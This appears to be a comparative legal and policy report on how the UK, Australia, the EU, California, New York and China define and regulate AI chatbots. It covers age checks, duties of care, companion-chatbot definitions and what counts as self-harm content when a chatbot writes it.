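The company might instead decide to let adults generate erotica. It would have to check a user's age, but it could wait until the user tries to open that mode and leave the homework help open to everyone.

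The companion and the assistant can therefore end up with the same duties, or the assistant can end up with stricter ones, depending on how well each provider controls its product. This fits how Australian children use them, since the survey for eSafety found that they take personal matters to assistants about as readily as to companions.

### The Digital Duty of Care Act

A chatbot can harm a child without producing anything the codes list. The Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Act 2026 instead imposes a general duty on providers. Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026) summarises this as a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable online harm. Providers must look for risks in their own services without waiting for complaints.

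The Australian Government consulted on the idea between November 2025 and January 2026 and published an exposure draft in September. The House of Representatives passed the bill in October with 23 amendments (Stan, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*). The opposition Coalition was against it, so the government needed the Greens' votes in the Senate. In return, the Greens obtained higher maximum penalties and a right for people to sue companies that breach the duty. On 25 November the Senate passed the bill by 36 votes to 23 and the House by 97 to 43 (ABC News, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk*).

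The duty protects people of all ages from seriously harmful material and conduct, and gives under-18s further protection from material such as pornography and content on suicide and eating disorders. Smalley (2026) reports in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* that providers must also assess their risks in writing every year and identify major design changes, such as endless scrolling, that create new harms. For a chatbot, a comparable change might be adding long-term memory of conversations, or a voice that sounds hurt when the user says goodbye.

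Australia's Digital Duty of Care legislation covers social media, games, apps and AI chatbots. Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* lists chatbot providers among the companies that must deal with risks from their content, features and tools. A chatbot provider therefore has this duty even if its product has no search engine and doesn't let users interact with each other.

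Low-risk services are outside the law. The Communications Minister, Anika Wells, gave the website of a café or a bookkeeper as an example (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). A café's booking bot would presumably be outside too, while a general assistant with millions of users would be hard to call low-risk. A maths tutoring chatbot used by a few hundred pupils is a more difficult case, because the company is small and the subject harmless, but a lonely pupil may start telling the chatbot about personal problems. Wells has said the government will work with small businesses to adjust which services count as low-risk.

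Some of the law's best-known measures will make little difference to chatbots. Social media companies must let users switch off algorithmic feeds, but a chatbot usually has no feed. Services will have 24 hours instead of 48 to respond to some complaints about bullying and abuse, which helps when other people can still see a post. The risk assessments, the protections for children and the rules on addictive design will affect chatbot providers more.

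### What applies now and what comes later

Parliament has passed the new duty, but it does not take effect until around late November 2027. Until then, chatbot providers must follow the Age-Restricted Material Codes and the Unlawful Material Codes and Standards. Australia's minimum age for social media accounts has applied since December 2025, but only to certain social media platforms.

When the duty takes effect, it will replace the codes and standards. Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026), a law firm's note on the exposure draft, adds that the duty will also replace the non-binding Basic Online Safety Expectations.

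This will make the law broader but may also make it less specific. Under the present codes, a companion app may check ages either at login or when a user reaches restricted material. A duty to take reasonable steps does not by itself specify such details, so providers will need more detailed rules or guidance. A company that built an age-check system for March 2026 can't be sure it will be enough at the end of 2027, though it would be odd if a method that satisfied a registered code suddenly became unreasonable.

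### Chatbots that simulate intimacy

The main provision written specifically for chatbots came from Kate Chaney, an independent MP. In June 2026 she had asked for more, urging the government in *Chaney slams Government dithering on AI policy* (2026) to consider extending the under-16 social media ban to all chatbots and companions that simulate emotional intimacy. She warned that seeking companionship from bots could cause children long-term psychological and social problems, and said the government's issues paper on the duty of care fell short on these harms.

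In October she proposed an amendment to the bill, and the government supported it. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reports that the amendment extends the bill's definition of harmful material and conduct to cover chatbots designed to simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships. Online services must protect children from these chatbots, but the amendment does not ban children from using chatbots in general.

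The Senate kept the provision. After the final vote, Stan listed chatbots being "barred from building emotional intimacy with children" among the law's effects. This summary makes the rule sound wider than the amendment Telecompaper describes, which concerns how a chatbot is designed and includes dependence as well as intimacy.

A reading tutor that praises a child and remembers her dog's name is friendly, but its maker did not design it to replace her friends. The imaginary companion app is much closer to the definition, even after its provider removes every explicit scene. If its characters beg the child to stay or tell her that nobody else understands her, the provider would struggle to argue that it had not designed the app to make her dependent. The provider would have a better argument if the characters were affectionate but regularly encouraged her to see her friends.

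Suppose a 14-year-old talks to a general assistant every night after his father dies, and gradually stops talking to anyone else. He has become dependent on it, but the provision on intimacy might not apply because the company designed the product to answer questions. The company could still have failed in its general duty if it should have foreseen this kind of use, and it would have difficulty arguing that it couldn't have, because so many children already talk to assistants about their feelings.

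A design test therefore gives companies a reason to avoid manipulative features, but it leaves their intentions open to dispute. Internal documents could settle some of these disputes, for example by showing that a company had instructed its characters to maximise the time children spend with them. Without such evidence, eSafety or a court would have to infer the purpose from how the product behaves.

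### The dispute over vague harms and censorship

The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the bill a "blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his Liberal Party wins the 2028 election. The party's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* says the draft has weak safeguards for free speech and journalism and gives the Communications Minister too much power. The United States ambassador, David Brat, argued that the bill's vaguely defined harms and large penalties would push platforms to censor lawful speech, and that it would burden American companies more than their competitors.

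Brat's argument applies even if no one in government wants to censor, because a company that cannot tell where the line is, and faces a huge penalty for crossing it, will stay well away from it. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Johnson and Ambrose (2026) make a related case in *Comments to Australia’s Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications*. They argue that overly broad definitions would complicate compliance, call for rules aimed narrowly at demonstrable harms, and warn that a right to sue would produce frivolous lawsuits. Mallesons, which was not campaigning against the bill, also saw a possible chilling effect on free expression and practical difficulties in treating users differently by age.

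The government generally answers that companies know their own products and that the dangers are no longer new. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told Parliament that the risks were unforeseen when the digital world was young but are now easy to recognise. Wells compared the law to compulsory seatbelts. She also denied that a revised definition of content promoting hatred of women would cover opinions about feminism, saying it targeted material that pushes violence and harassment at children.

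An independent analysis gives some support to the view that the duty is narrower than its opponents claim. In September the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) noted that the exposure draft defines a safe online environment in terms of harmful content and conduct. UTS found little to suggest that the duty would extend in practice to risks to elections, media freedom or fundamental rights, which are central to the EU's Digital Services Act. It was concerned that the protections were too narrow, the opposite of the Coalition's complaint. However, both houses have since passed amendments that widened the bill.

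eSafety's replies mostly concern the existing codes. It points out that adults keep full access to lawful material, that the codes' opening terms recognise freedom of expression, and that it pursues failures of systems. These are real limits, and they show that a regulator can protect children without removing lawful material for everybody. But the codes are about to be replaced, so the reassurance will hold only as far as the new rules and guidance keep those limits.

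The censorship argument seems weak for chatbots in one respect, because a company that stops its chatbot from writing about suicide methods has not deleted anyone's post or silenced a political opponent. But it seems strong in another, because a company worried about penalties could make its chatbot refuse the whole subject, even when a user wants to discuss a friend's death or her own thoughts. That would also end the helpful conversations that some British adults reported in the poll described earlier.

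Vagueness is also more of a problem for some harms than others. A provider can recognise instructions for self-harm and test whether its chatbot gives them, so Albanese's claim that the dangers are easy to recognise is fair for that kind of harm. It is much harder to test whether a chatbot is encouraging a child to depend on it in place of other people, since the signs may take months to appear and some of them are outside the conversation. Companies will probably need examples from eSafety of what it considers acceptable in such cases.

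### The same chatbot in both countries

The imaginary companion app talks only to its user, does not search the web and writes sexual text on request. The UK's Online Safety Act places no duties on it, but since March 2026 Australia has required its provider to confirm that users are adults before giving them sexual text. The table shows what happens when the provider changes one thing about this version.

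| Version of the app | UK Online Safety Act | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Original version | No duties | Age check under the codes |
| Filters reliably block all age-restricted material | No duties | No age check under the codes |
| Provider adds live web search | Duties on replies that draw on search results | Age check still needed |
| Characters also encourage children to depend on them | No duties | Nothing extra under the codes; covered by the new Act from late 2027 |

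A British provider can change its legal position by adding or removing features, some of which have little to do with danger. It could avoid the Online Safety Act by removing web search, though its chatbot's answers about self-harm might then be worse. An Australian provider can avoid age checks only by making its chatbot safer for children, which is a better incentive.

The British test is easier to apply. A provider can usually see before launch whether its chatbot searches the web or lets users share replies. In Australia, it has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough, even though its model may behave differently after an update. Large companies can pay people to test the safeguards continually, but a developer working alone might find it easier to check everyone's age or leave the Australian market.

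The Liberal Democrat spokesperson complained in a Commons debate (Hansard) that the British approach misses one-to-one conversations, where she said some of the most acute harms occur. Parliament could add them as a new category, but Lauro Fava, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thinks the Online Safety Act is already too prescriptive (*‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’*). The Australian duty can cover new kinds of product without a new definition each time, but users and providers have to wait longer to learn exactly what it requires.

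The ministers' new power would let the UK regulate the imaginary app, but only for illegal content and help with crime. Even after regulations, a British 15-year-old might be able to have conversations on the app that its provider must keep behind an age check in Australia. The gap is currently smaller for adults, because the Age-Restricted Material Codes do not stop the Australian app from showing lawful self-harm material in conversations with even vulnerable users, once it has confirmed they are adults. The new duty may cover some of these conversations from late 2027, because it also protects adults from seriously harmful material.

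## How the EU, US states and China define the services they regulate

The European Union, like the UK, sorts internet services by what they do, and it places its strictest duties on those with the most users. California and New York regulate companion chatbots, but they define them so differently that ChatGPT is probably covered in California but probably not in New York. China's proposed rules apply to services that imitate a person and interact emotionally with the user.

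### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, covers only "intermediary services", which handle information that other people provide. It lists three kinds. A mere conduit transmits information or provides access to a network, as a broadband company does. A caching service keeps temporary copies to speed up transmission. A hosting service stores information that a user supplies, at the user's request.

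Under the DSA, a hosting service becomes an online platform if it makes users' information available to the public at their request. "The public" means a potentially unlimited number of people, so a closed group chat does not make a chatbot a platform in the EU, although it does make the chatbot a user-to-user service in the UK. Public sharing does not make a service a platform if it is only a minor, ancillary feature of another service, cannot work without that service and was not added to evade the law. A private image app with a small public gallery might therefore fall outside the EU's platform rules, but the gallery would bring it under the UK's Online Safety Act.

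The EU's Digital Services Act defines an online search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites", or all those in one language, on any subject. A homework helper that queries two textbook databases would not qualify, though a literal reading of the British definition would include it. The results may be in any format, so an answer written by a model can count, as can a list of links.

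A site where users publish their own characters fits the platform definition fairly easily, because users write the descriptions and anyone can see them. The replies are harder to classify, since no user wrote them. A companion app whose staff write the characters may not fit any of the definitions. It may store what the user types, which looks like hosting, but the user did not provide its replies.

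The legal scholar Joan Barata, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, doubted that even ChatGPT fit any of the three categories. He said regulators could impose many obligations on it if they treated it as a host, but would struggle to apply the obligations about content policies, because developers build some of a chatbot's policies into the system instead of writing them as rules.

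The DSA's duties also depend on size. Small companies are exempt from publishing annual reports on content moderation. The European Commission can designate a platform or search engine as "very large" if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Novi, the companion app that Ofcom is investigating, would be far below this threshold even if it counted as a platform.

### ChatGPT's designation

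On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. It must assess and reduce the risks its service creates, including harm to minors and to users' mental well-being. The Commission will supervise it together with the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because OpenAI's EU establishment is in Ireland.

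The European Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web to answer a prompt. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the Commission, and OpenAI in its transparency reports, had treated ChatGPT as a search engine since 2024. Only the level of its duties changed in August.

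OpenAI's figure of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU covers the six months to the end of March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. It includes only people who use ChatGPT's search function, because the DSA defines a search engine's users as people who submit a query and see indexed results. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that they are only part of ChatGPT's European audience. A chatbot with no search function and no public sharing could have twice as many users and still not qualify for designation.

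### Whether the designation covers conversations

*Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) cites Politico reporting that the designation leaves most conversations uncovered. Asking ChatGPT for the names of candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, but discussing whom to vote for may not. Similarly, the DSA would presumably cover a teenager's request for a forum about fasting, but may not cover the hour she then spends talking to ChatGPT about her weight. The British Act divides ChatGPT's replies in much the same way.

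The DSA requires very large services to assess risks from their design and from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that the chat function is one such system. The Commission says its new investigative powers extend to any related system. Vermeulen and Lemoine's argument is plausible, because the same model writes up the search results and continues the conversation, and users see a single product. But the DSA expressly excludes services that are not intermediaries, and OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot bring such a service under the DSA by calling it a related system. Snapchat is a partial precedent, since the Commission designated it for its social network and not for its messaging service.

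Even if the argument fails, Vermeulen and Lemoine think the risk assessment will reveal a good deal about how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites information. Researchers vetted by regulators will also be able to request data to study those risks. That data would help them study how often ChatGPT's search leads children to pro-anorexia sites, but perhaps not what the chatbot tells children in conversation.

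Stan also says the Commission may have preferred the search label because calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its replies come from somebody else. Platform law protects companies from liability for material their users upload. The concern is reasonable, but the platform label would probably have given OpenAI less protection than Stan suggests. The DSA's exemption for hosts covers only information "provided by a recipient of the service", and a user who types a question has not provided the answer.

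Regulators treat a chatbot differently when it is part of a social network. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* cites a Commission source who said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is. The Commission had already indicated that the DSA could cover a large AI model built into a designated service. The EU and the UK therefore both find Grok easier to regulate on X than in its own app.

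### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems directly, whether or not they carry other people's content. Article 50 requires providers of systems intended to interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this rule. The rule covers companion apps, general assistants and shops' chatbots, but it does not restrict what they may say.

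Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans several kinds of AI system, including those that distort people's behaviour through manipulation or by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age or disability. The ban on these systems applies only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A companion chatbot that begs a lonely 12-year-old not to log off might be banned. The regulator would have to show both the distortion and the actual or likely harm, which is difficult when a child's distress has several possible causes.

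The Act's heavier duties mostly depend on whether a system's intended purpose is on a list of high-risk uses. The list doesn't include companionship, but it does include recognising emotions from biometric data, so a companion that infers a user's mood from their voice could be high-risk. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these duties. Until the duties apply, providers of ordinary standalone companions in the EU must disclose that the companions are AI and avoid prohibited manipulation, but neither law gives them a general duty to assess the risk of self-harm.

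### California's definition of a companion chatbot

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 243 (SB 243) on 13 October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. He did not sign a second bill, AB 1064, which child advocates thought would protect children better, according to the news site CalMatters (2025).

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives human-like replies adapted to what users write, and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing anthropomorphic features and "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". The duties fall on the operator, defined as whoever makes a platform with such chatbots available to a user in California. A start-up that offers Californians a companion built on another company's model is therefore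 an operator.

The law excludes three kinds of bot:

- a bot used only for customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance
- a video game bot that can reply only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct
- a standalone voice-controlled speaker that does not sustain a relationship or produce output likely to elicit an emotional response

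The exclusions are narrow. A video game character is excluded if it can discuss only the game, but not if a player can get it to talk about her divorce. A smart speaker that sets timers is excluded, but it could lose the exclusion if its maker connects it to a language model that remembers the family and asks about their day.

The definition does not exclude general assistants, and an assistant that remembers its users seems to fit it. Such an assistant adapts its replies, writes like a person and can refer to earlier conversations. Many people already use assistants for personal and emotional conversations, which is good evidence that assistants can meet social needs. A provider could argue that its product falls under the exclusion for productivity, but that exclusion requires the bot to be used "only" for the listed purposes.

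Law firms mostly read the definition broadly. ZwillGen thinks it is likely to cover most general-purpose language models, because it depends on what a chatbot can do and not on what its maker designed it for. ZwillGen considers it enough that a user can prompt the model to show human-like qualities and that the system can hold a conversation of several turns. CalMatters likewise gave ChatGPT as an example of a chatbot whose company would have to add safeguards. Crowell & Moring's *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* warns that the definition may include website chatbots and virtual assistants with apparently harmless purposes.

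There is some evidence that legislators meant to regulate a narrower group of services. An analysis of the bill prepared for the California Legislature contrasted general-use models such as ChatGPT and Gemini with Replika and Character.ai, which their makers explicitly market as companions. A provider of a general-use model could cite this analysis in court, but the definition does not mention marketing, and its plain meaning weighs against the provider.

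An assistant without memory is harder to classify. If an "interaction" is one exchange of messages, any chatbot that can follow a conversation maintains some continuity across several interactions. If it is a whole session, a chatbot that forgets each session when it ends may not sustain a relationship. The word "including" adds to the uncertainty, because memory may be only one of several ways to meet a user's social needs.

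Courts may have to decide whether SB 243 covers an assistant, because the law lets people injured by a violation sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation. A cautious provider would probably assume that it does, since the main duty is to have a published protocol on self-harm content, which the provider of a popular assistant should want anyway.

### New York's definition

New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship. To be covered, a system must remember earlier conversations and preferences to personalise the interaction, ask emotional questions that the user did not prompt, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters.

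New York's law excludes systems that a business uses solely for customer service, or solely for internal purposes or employee productivity. It also excludes systems primarily designed and marketed for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance, which could exempt a general assistant. California's exclusion is narrower, because a provider must show that its bot is used only for work of this kind.

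The assistant with memory clearly does the first of the three things, and it does the third whenever a user confides in it. It is less certain that it does the second, asking emotional questions unprompted. If a user says she has an interview tomorrow and the assistant asks how she feels about it, the question may count as part of a response to her prompt. If it greets her the next evening by asking whether she is still anxious, the question is unprompted. The provider could still argue that it did not design the assistant to simulate a relationship and that it sells the product mainly for work and research.

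New York's law therefore probably doesn't cover an ordinary general assistant. A company that adds a flirtatious persona with its own name and memory would have a much weaker argument that the persona falls outside the law, even if the same model wrote spreadsheets elsewhere in the app.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* calls California's definition slightly broader because that definition does not mention remembering a user's history or sending unsolicited prompts. The difference could be large in practice, since it may determine whether a law covers the most widely used chatbots or only apps sold as friends and partners.

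A test based on a service's design is easier to justify for requirements that suit companion apps, such as repeated reminders that the companion is not a person. It works less well for suicide prevention, because people in crisis may turn to whichever chatbot they already use. New York's approach excludes many office tools, but also conversations that seem to users much like the ones it covers.

### California's new law for children

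SB 243 gave minors extra protection only if the operator knew they were minors. Newsom approved a replacement, Senate Bill 1119, on 10 September 2026. The bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), names its new chapter "Adam's Law" and keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. Whether that definition covers ChatGPT now affects a much longer list of duties.

An operator must either determine each user's age or apply the protections for children to everyone. It determines age mainly from the age bracket that a phone's operating system or an app store supplies. An operator that does not check ages must treat adults as children until it actually knows that they are adults. By default, these adults could use the chatbot for only an hour at a time and two hours a day, and it would not carry over what they told it in earlier conversations.

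Only a parent can change these settings for a child. The law still covers an assistant with memory turned off, because the definition depends on what the system is capable of. Otherwise, an operator could avoid the child-safety rules by turning memory off to comply with one of them.

The law also requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, discouraging breaks or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. These rules cover a chatbot's behaviour rather than its design, so unlike Australia's provision on simulated intimacy, they could clearly help the 14-year-old who talks to a general assistant every night after his father's death.

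Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, the operator must assess the risks to children and take measures to reduce them. The assessment covers psychological harm only if it is severe, foreseeable and would affect "a reasonable child". This could leave out a reply that would have little effect on most children but would badly hurt a child with an eating disorder. A careful operator would still treat children with such conditions as a foreseeable group of users.

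An operator that excludes children avoids most of these duties, but it must still determine users' ages and publish how it does so. Universities that offer a companion chatbot solely for education are exempt, as are employers that offer one solely to their staff. The university exemption does not cover secondary schools, whose pupils are nearly all children.

Most of the new duties begin on 1 July 2027. The bill also deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, such as reminding them every three hours to take a break, but the amended section gives no date for the deletion. Californian laws normally take effect on 1 January after the governor signs them, so the old protections seem likely to lapse six months before their replacements begin. The general duty to have a self-harm protocol would continue throughout.

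### The threat of federal pre-emption

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law in the United States. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also asked officials to draft a federal law that would pre-empt state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy.

An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so California's and New York's laws remain binding unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. The order also says the proposed federal law should not pre-empt otherwise lawful state child-safety protections. SB 1119 is therefore fairly safe from pre-emption, at least under the administration's proposal. SB 243's protocol and New York's law are at greater risk because they also protect adults.

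The child safety exception applies to the proposed legislation, not to the task force, which could still sue over a child safety law. Companies could also sue, for example by arguing that rules on what a chatbot says restrict speech. Congress could write a broader exception than the administration's, or none.

In October 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to check users' ages. If Congress passed it, its definition of a companion would matter more than the differences between the state laws.

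### China's rules on human-like interaction

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on human-like AI interaction services in December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026. Later versions may differ from the draft.

The draft covers products and services offered to the public in China that simulate human personality traits, ways of thinking and communication styles, and that interact emotionally with people through text, images, audio or video. It applies regardless of whether a service has search or sharing features. It sets no minimum number of users, although larger services would have to undergo a security assessment.

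The draft clearly covers companion apps. It would not cover an assistant that only translates contracts, because that assistant does not interact emotionally with anyone. An assistant that comforts a user after a bad day is harder to classify. If one sympathetic reply counts as emotional interaction, the draft covers nearly every modern chatbot, since developers train them to respond kindly. A narrower reading would cover only services that regularly offer emotional interaction.

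The draft's test falls between California's and New York's. Like California's, it does not require a chatbot to remember the user. But the chatbot must actually simulate a person and interact emotionally, whereas in California it only needs to be capable of meeting social needs. The draft would also require providers to obtain a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor, so a provider would need to know whether its chatbot was offering such companionship and whether the user was a minor.

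### Four chatbots under each law

The table compares four hypothetical chatbots. The assistant has web search and memory, and its provider sells it mainly for work and study. The companion app remembers its users and asks about their feelings, but it has no search or sharing, and its filters block sexual and self-harm material. The character site lets users publish characters that also remember people and ask about their feelings. The shop's bot answers questions about orders and searches only the shop's catalogue. Australia's entries describe the codes that apply until late 2027, and China's describe the draft.

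| Law | General assistant | Companion app | Character site | Shop's bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Replies that draw on search results | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Australian codes | Age check if safeguards are inadequate | No age check while filters work | Age check if safeguards are inadequate | Probably no age check |
| EU Digital Services Act | Search function; chat disputed | Probably not covered | Covered as a platform; replies disputed | Probably not covered |
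| EU AI Act | Must disclose that it is AI | Must disclose that it is AI | Must disclose that it is AI | Must disclose that it is AI |
| California SB 243 | Probably covered | Covered | Covered | Excluded |
| New York | Probably excluded | Covered | Probably covered | Excluded |
| China (draft) | Depends on emotional interaction | Covered | Covered | Probably not covered |

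## What counts as self-harm content when a chatbot writes it

"Self-harm content" is a label for several legal categories with different tests. The strictest British category depends on a person's intent, which makes it awkward to apply when no person wrote the text. Britain's rules for children and Australia's codes depend on the text and its likely effect, so they are easier to apply to a chatbot.

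### The two British offences

In the UK, self-harm content is illegal if it amounts to one of two crimes. The older one, under the Suicide Act 1961, is doing something capable of encouraging or assisting another person's suicide or attempted suicide, with the intention of encouraging or assisting it. It is a crime even if no attempt follows.

The other crime is encouraging or assisting serious self-harm, under section 184 of the Online Safety Act (Part 10, *Communications offences*). "Serious" means grievous bodily harm in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, or severe injury in Scotland, and successive acts of self-harm count together if they add up to that. The offender need not have a particular victim in mind, and nobody has to come to harm. Ofcom's *Illegal Harms updates* (2026) add that content about eating disorders can amount to this offence if it assists or encourages harmful behaviour.

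The suicide offence was on the list of priority offences from the start. The self-harm offence was added on 8 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Online Safety Act (Priority Offences) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*. Ofcom tells providers to assess suicide and self-harm as a single kind of harm, but defines them separately because the crimes are different.

Parliament has voted to replace section 184, which covers only communications, with section 135 of the Crime and Policing Act, which covers any act that is capable of encouraging or assisting serious self-harm and intended to do so. The maximum sentence is five years. The broader scope makes little difference to chatbots, which can only communicate. The new definition of serious self-harm drops the express wording on successive acts, although a court might still read it as covering them.

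The new offence that replaces section 184 needs regulations to bring it into force, and a separate order in Northern Ireland. In late August 2026 the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked section 136, which repeals section 184, as prospective, so section 184 was still the offence in force. Section 136 does not update the priority list, which names section 184. A court would probably read that reference as covering the new offence, as courts usually do when Parliament re-enacts a provision in a modified form, but it would be tidier for ministers to amend the list.

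An amendment proposed in the Lords in March 2026 would have required ministers to consult self-harm charities, clinicians and lawyers on matters including the new offence's intent requirement, and then to issue guidance on the offence (Parallel Parliament). The self-harm sections of the final Act contain no such duty.

Talking about suicide or self-harm is not a crime. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that when Ofcom ruled against an online suicide forum, it relied on content that could amount to unlawful encouragement or assistance, not merely on the presence of discussion. Ofcom accepts that most content about self-harm falls short of the offence. Even someone who posts practical information about a method may lack the intent required, for example if they are trying to reduce the danger to others or are describing their own past.

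### Lawful content that can harm children

The second British category covers content that encourages, promotes or provides instructions for suicide, deliberate self-injury, or eating disorders and associated behaviours. The *Online Safety Act 2023* requires providers of regulated services to protect under-18s from it. The category does not depend on the author's state of mind, so a well-meaning post can fall into it, and the injury need not be serious. Adults may see the same content unless it is illegal.

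The Act also has a residual category for content that presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children. This could matter for chatbots, which may do harm without mentioning self-harm.

### Australia's definition

Australia's codes define self-harm material as material that encourages, promotes or provides instruction for suicide, deliberate self-injury, an eating disorder or associated behaviour, which is nearly the same wording as the British rules for children. The eSafety Commissioner's *Self-harm material consultation summary* (2026) explains that the definition includes text and AI-generated material, and that eSafety started from Ofcom's terms so that companies operating in both countries would face similar rules.

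Content can count as promoting or encouraging self-harm even if it does so unintentionally or implicitly, for example by romanticising or normalising it. Instructions count if somebody could copy them, which may take very little detail.

The Australian definition, unlike the British one, also requires the material to be "class 2", meaning broadly that the national classification scheme would restrict it to adults because of its impact. A passing mention of self-harm is unlikely to qualify. Interactive material may have a higher impact than something briefly overheard, so a chatbot's reply could be age-restricted where a similar line in a film would not be.

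The National Classification Board rates individual works on request, and the scheme has no method for classifying millions of online items. Providers therefore have to judge the impact of material themselves. Some suicide material may also be serious enough to fall under the Unlawful Material Codes.

### Whose intent counts

Both British offences require intent, which a chatbot lacks. Ofcom's *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026) states that bots "are not alive, so cannot commit offences".

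Under section 192 of the Online Safety Act, providers judge content to be illegal when they have reasonable grounds to infer that somebody did the prohibited act with the necessary state of mind, and no reasonable grounds to infer a defence. This standard is lower than a criminal court's, and the judgement has no criminal consequences for the user.

Under section 192, when "a bot or other automated tool" generates content, the provider considers the conduct and state of mind of the person who may be assumed to control the tool, or of the person who actually controls it if the provider knows who that is.

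When a spam account urges people to hurt themselves every ten minutes, a moderator may not know who runs it but can reasonably assume that someone does and that this person means what it posts. Ofcom describes a bot as software that a person has programmed for a specific or predefined task, and gives weather forecasts and out-of-hours customer replies as harmless examples. A language model, however, composes a new answer each time, so the person who set it up does not know what it will write.

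The person in control might be the user. If a member of a group chat prompts the chatbot to taunt another member into injuring himself, the provider can easily infer the prompter's intent. In a private conversation, however, the user is usually the person at risk, and both offences concern encouraging somebody else.

On a site with user-made characters, the character's creator might also have the necessary intent. Someone who creates a character to push lonely people towards suicide probably does, even without knowing who will talk to it. But most creators write a short personality description and have no idea what the model will write months later.

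The remaining candidate for control of the chatbot is the provider, which chose the model, wrote its instructions and can change both. This is the most natural meaning of control, but the provider rarely has the required intent. A company's intent comes from the people who run it, and they normally want the chatbot to refuse. Carelessness is not enough for either offence.

English courts let a jury find that a defendant intended a result if the defendant foresaw it as virtually certain, and a company with hundreds of millions of users may well foresee that some replies will encourage self-harm. That reasoning could make every large provider an offender, so a court would probably resist applying it here. The new self-harm offence also exempts companies that merely provide the internet service someone uses to send a communication. A chatbot provider arguably does more, because its own model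 composes the message.

One plausible way to treat a reply that no person wrote or reviewed is to judge the words as if a person assumed to control the chatbot had meant them. Ofcom takes a similar approach to some other offences, where a provider can usually infer intent from a post whose meaning is clear. This would protect users better, and nobody would be convicted as a result.

The other approach is to look at the chatbot's real controller, find no intent, and conclude that the reply is not illegal content. This fits section 192 better, because the assumption about a controller applies only when the provider doesn't know the actual one, and a company knows who controls its own chatbot. Oddly, though, the provider then has to judge its own state of mind, and will nearly always find that it had no intent.

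Ofcom's guidance allows a provider to apply its own terms and conditions instead of judging whether content is illegal, as long as those terms prohibit at least everything the law does. A rule against encouraging suicide, whether a person or a chatbot wrote the content, would cover the worst replies without any inquiry into intent. But a provider with weak terms could still argue that it had no duty to act.

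The issue will matter more if ministers extend the Act to standalone chatbots, because their new power covers only illegal content. Regulations that copied the existing test could leave out many of the replies that prompted the new power. Ministers could write a different test, such as whether the reply would be illegal if a person had written it with the same apparent intent.

Intent is easier to find when a user reposts a chatbot's reply outside the chat. Ofcom treats reposted content as new content and considers the state of mind of the person who reposts it. If a user copies a chatbot's reply into a forum to encourage others to self-harm, the post may be illegal even if the original reply was not.

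### What mental health services told eSafety

eSafety consulted eight Australian organisations about how to recognise harmful material, including Beyond Blue, Kids Helpline, headspace and the Butterfly Foundation, which specialises in eating disorders. The eSafety Commissioner published the summary in April 2026 as an account of their views, which eSafety does not necessarily endorse. It is not regulatory guidance.

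The organisations treated detail as one of the main signs of harm. A post saying that someone died by suicide usually has a lower impact than one describing how they died. Statistics, clinical information, advice on coping and encouragement to seek help are also usually lower-impact, as are debates about assisted dying laws and religious discussion of the afterlife. Material has a higher impact if it gives enough detail to copy, depicts self-harm graphically or presents suicide as romantic or as a solution.

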